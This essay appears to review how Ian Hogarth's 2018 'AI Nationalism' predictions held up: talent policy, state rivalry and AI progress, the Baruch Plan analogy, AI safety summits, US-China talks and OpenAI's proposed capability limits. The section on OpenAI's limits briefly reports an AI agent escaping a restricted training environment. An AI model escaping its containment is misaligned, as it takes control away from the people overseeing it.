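A government that wants to win an AI race should admit more researchers, especially when its rival is training so many. In October 2023 President Biden ordered officials to make visas easier for AI experts to get, but Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Brookings' *The closing window of opportunity for US global technology leadership* (2026) argues that restoring the inflow of foreign talent is the most important thing the United States can do to keep its lead.

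The reasons for the fee were mostly domestic. Trump's order, Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), says employers use the visa to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. This accusation is aimed mainly at outsourcing companies, and large ones reportedly cut their visa registrations by 92%, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Since February 2026 the lottery for H-1B visas has also favoured better-paid jobs (Particle's *Appeals Court Speeds Challenge to $100,000 H‑1B Fee* (2026)), which should help AI researchers. Meta or Google can afford $100,000 for someone it badly wants, but a start-up with ten employees often can't, and employers may not yet think a recent graduate is worth the money.

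Security is also an argument for turning some researchers away, since they may take what they learn to a rival. Yang learned a great deal in Pittsburgh before he founded Moonshot. But for every researcher in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, nearly nine stayed in America. Whether it makes sense to turn researchers away depends on which of Hogarth's possibilities is right. If a few geniuses decide the race, losing one Yang could outweigh keeping many others. But keeping out nine useful researchers to stop one is a mistake if numbers matter more, as the evidence suggests.

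Excluding foreign scientists can also directly strengthen a rival country. In 1950 the United States took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of being a communist. It deported him five years later, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

### Verdict

The prediction that states would do more to attract AI talent partly came true. China, Britain, Canada and the European Union expanded their recruitment, but the United States, which still draws more foreign researchers than any other country, made it harder and more expensive for them to come.

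Governments were already competing for AI researchers when "AI Nationalism" was published in June 2018. Canada had launched a national AI strategy in March 2017, largely to attract and keep researchers, and China's July 2017 plan promised top scientists special channels and competitive pay, according to MacroPolo (2019). Hogarth noted China's incentives for foreign talent, but he did not predict that China would restrict its researchers' travel or that the United States would become so much less welcoming to foreign ones.

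## Whether rivalry sped up AI and whether cooperation followed

A country that turns researchers away probably slows AI down, at least at home, but Hogarth thought an arms race between states would speed it up overall and bring AGI sooner. He also thought AI nationalism would be a phase, after which countries might treat AI as a global public good.

AI has progressed very fast since 2018, but that alone doesn't support Hogarth's first claim, because companies were already competing hard. In May 2018 OpenAI estimated, in an analysis Hogarth cited, that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Showing that states sped up AI would require evidence that they gave developers money, chips or freedom the developers would otherwise have lacked, and that AI improved faster as a result. The claim about AGI is even harder to test, since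 nobody knows when AGI would arrive without a race.

### What states contributed

Governments supplied only a small part of the money for AI development. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The maximum for one agreement would have paid for less than five days of OpenAI's estimated computing costs that year.

Rivalry with China had more influence on rules. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025, and he titled his AI Action Plan that July *Winning the Race*. He also sped up permits for data centres and ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies also cited the rivalry when lobbying. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material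 and American ones could not.

These changes probably made little difference to the speed of progress. Biden's order mainly required the developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, which hardly slowed them. Faster permits probably helped more, because data centres often wait years for power.

Rivalry may have mattered most by discouraging governments from slowing AI down. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. A common reply was that China would use the time to catch up. If governments would have imposed a pause without that fear, rivalry sped up AI, but there is no way to know whether they would have.

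State rivalry also slowed some developers. American export controls made computing power scarce in China, and the June 2026 directive took Anthropic's best models offline for more than two weeks.

Foreign competition can speed up AI without any help from states. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. A Chinese hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so this looks more like ordinary competition between companies than rivalry between states.

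### What drove the progress

Progress accelerated, and the timing suggests a technical cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on an index combining many tests of AI models rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the rate increasing in April 2024. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Companies developed these models to compete with one another. Government policies can take years to have an effect, though, so the timing doesn't rule them out as a cause.

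In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

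This weakens the link Hogarth drew between national budgets and the speed of AI. He accepted that more funding does not always bring more progress, but thought it prudent to assume that it would. Money still matters in Kaplan's account, because he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to find the better algorithms. But private investors provided most of that money. Kaplan was also describing only one company, which benefits from a reputation for efficiency.

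AI itself is now another cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But the amount of code is a poor measure of progress, and outsiders can't easily check the better measures. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the question with unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

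Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to improve even faster as it does more of the research, including if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That would make it even harder to tell how much states contributed.

### A public good and the Baruch Plan

Hogarth wanted AI to become a public good like GPS, the internet's basic protocols or the English language. He thought the best way to achieve this was a non-profit global organisation representing all countries, "some kind of cross between Wikipedia, and The UN". GPS is an odd example, because the American military built and still runs it. Other countries use it for free but have no say in it, which is closer to the dependence Hogarth feared.

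To counterbalance nationalism in the meantime, he proposed "something analogous to The Baruch Plan", led by organisations such as DeepMind and OpenAI. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the original plan to a United Nations commission in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. It would license safer uses and inspect all countries. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

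The Soviet Union objected to this order because it would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. It proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange inspections later, which would have required the Americans to give up their advantage on trust. It also refused to surrender its veto. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

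The Baruch Plan might have failed however it was worded. In 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, and the United States tested two in the Pacific within weeks of Baruch's speech.

Some cooperation followed the start of the nuclear arms race. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. This is a precedent for Hogarth's sequence of rivalry and then cooperation, but the cooperation took more than a decade to arrive, and the great powers kept their weapons.

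An AI agreement would need something to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium, which is scarce, and bomb factories, which are large. Many proposals for AI agreements treat big clusters of chips as the equivalent. On LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures weaken such proposals. If developers can train leading models with fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller and unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another commenter replied that the figures cover only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have needed more. The worry still seems justified, because as algorithms improve, inspectors would have to look for smaller amounts of computing power.

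### What became of OpenAI and Hogarth

In 2018 Hogarth praised OpenAI as a step towards the global organisation he wanted, because it was a non-profit. Nine months later OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it replaced this arrangement with a company whose investors own ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Microsoft held about 27% of the shares and the non-profit about 26%. The non-profit still has formal control because it can appoint the company's directors, but OpenAI has become the kind of company that Hogarth hoped it would be an alternative to.

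By April 2023 Hogarth was more worried about companies than states. In a Financial Times essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, he criticised a race whose main competitors included OpenAI and DeepMind, which he had once wanted to lead an international scheme. He suggested a much stricter version of his 2018 idea, in which the most dangerous research would be confined to a secure site run by an intergovernmental body, like the particle physics laboratory CERN, and banned everywhere else.

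Two months later the British government made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce, which it had set up with £100 million, partly to give Britain "sovereign capabilities" in AI. Under Hogarth the taskforce concentrated on testing leading models for dangerous abilities. That November it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In this role he pursued both aims of his essay, strengthening his country's position in AI and trying to use that position for international ends.

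Hogarth has said little in public about how his forecast turned out. His most explicit judgement probably came in 2019, when he and Benaich published grades for their four geopolitical predictions and marked three as misses.

### Statements and commitments

Hogarth's taskforce helped prepare the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Since then governments and companies have agreed on a good deal, but very little of it is binding:

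| Step | Date | What was agreed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and withhold models with intolerable risks | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature in September 2024 | Governments would protect human rights and democracy when they use or regulate AI | Binds countries that ratify it, but exempts national security |
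| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries supported open and inclusive AI | None |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a forum for governments | No power over states or companies |
| Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 countries endorsed voluntary cooperation | None |

Bletchley was an achievement because the United States and China both signed the declaration, a year after the first American chip controls. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, and in February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against the members of the UN panel in the General Assembly. China, meanwhile, has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai, and states now compete over international bodies too.

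### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The most important talks of 2026 were between the United States and China, the two leading powers. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still used the term "AI".

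Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to build the channel and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

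Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions", then only of major operations. A drone that chooses a single target might break the first version of the rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

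At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules for AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States had tightened its chip controls three days earlier. Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement. That is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles while competing in almost everything else, but their treaties included numerical limits and ways to verify them. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

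### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, is the closest thing to Hogarth's company-led Baruch Plan. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious laboratories fall behind. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company had paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment.

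OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 every time, its perplexity is 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

loss = ln(perplexity), so ln(10) ≈ 2.3

A lower loss is better. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Laboratories could obey the limit and put more effort into reinforcement learning.

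An estimate for open-weight models supports this objection. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov calculated that capabilities improved 52% as fast among models with the same perplexity as they did at the open-weight frontier. A cap might therefore halve the speed of progress at most, and it could have a smaller effect because laboratories would work harder on everything it did not cover.

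Both companies gave up something by publishing these figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. But OpenAI's proposal so far leaves out the parts that would be hardest to agree on. Constantin notes that it has no initial limit, no inspector and no penalty. Baruch's plan had inspectors and penalties, and the Soviet Union rejected it largely because of them.

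### Verdict on acceleration and cooperation

The claim that an arms race would speed up AI cannot be judged. Private money and better algorithms explain most of the progress. State rivalry helped some developers and held others back, and its largest effect may have been to prevent restrictions that governments might never have imposed anyway. AI was already progressing rapidly in June 2018, but companies were responsible for nearly all of that progress.

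Hogarth's prediction that AI nationalism would come before AI became a global public good cannot be judged either, because he gave no date for the end of the nationalist phase. That phase did arrive, as the trend in June 2018 suggested it would. There were also faint signs of cooperation at the time, since Canada and France had announced an international study group on AI six days before the essay. By December 2026 the United States and China were at least discussing the dangers of AI, but no organisation resembled the cross between Wikipedia and the UN that Hogarth had described, and neither country had accepted a binding limit on the AI it could build.
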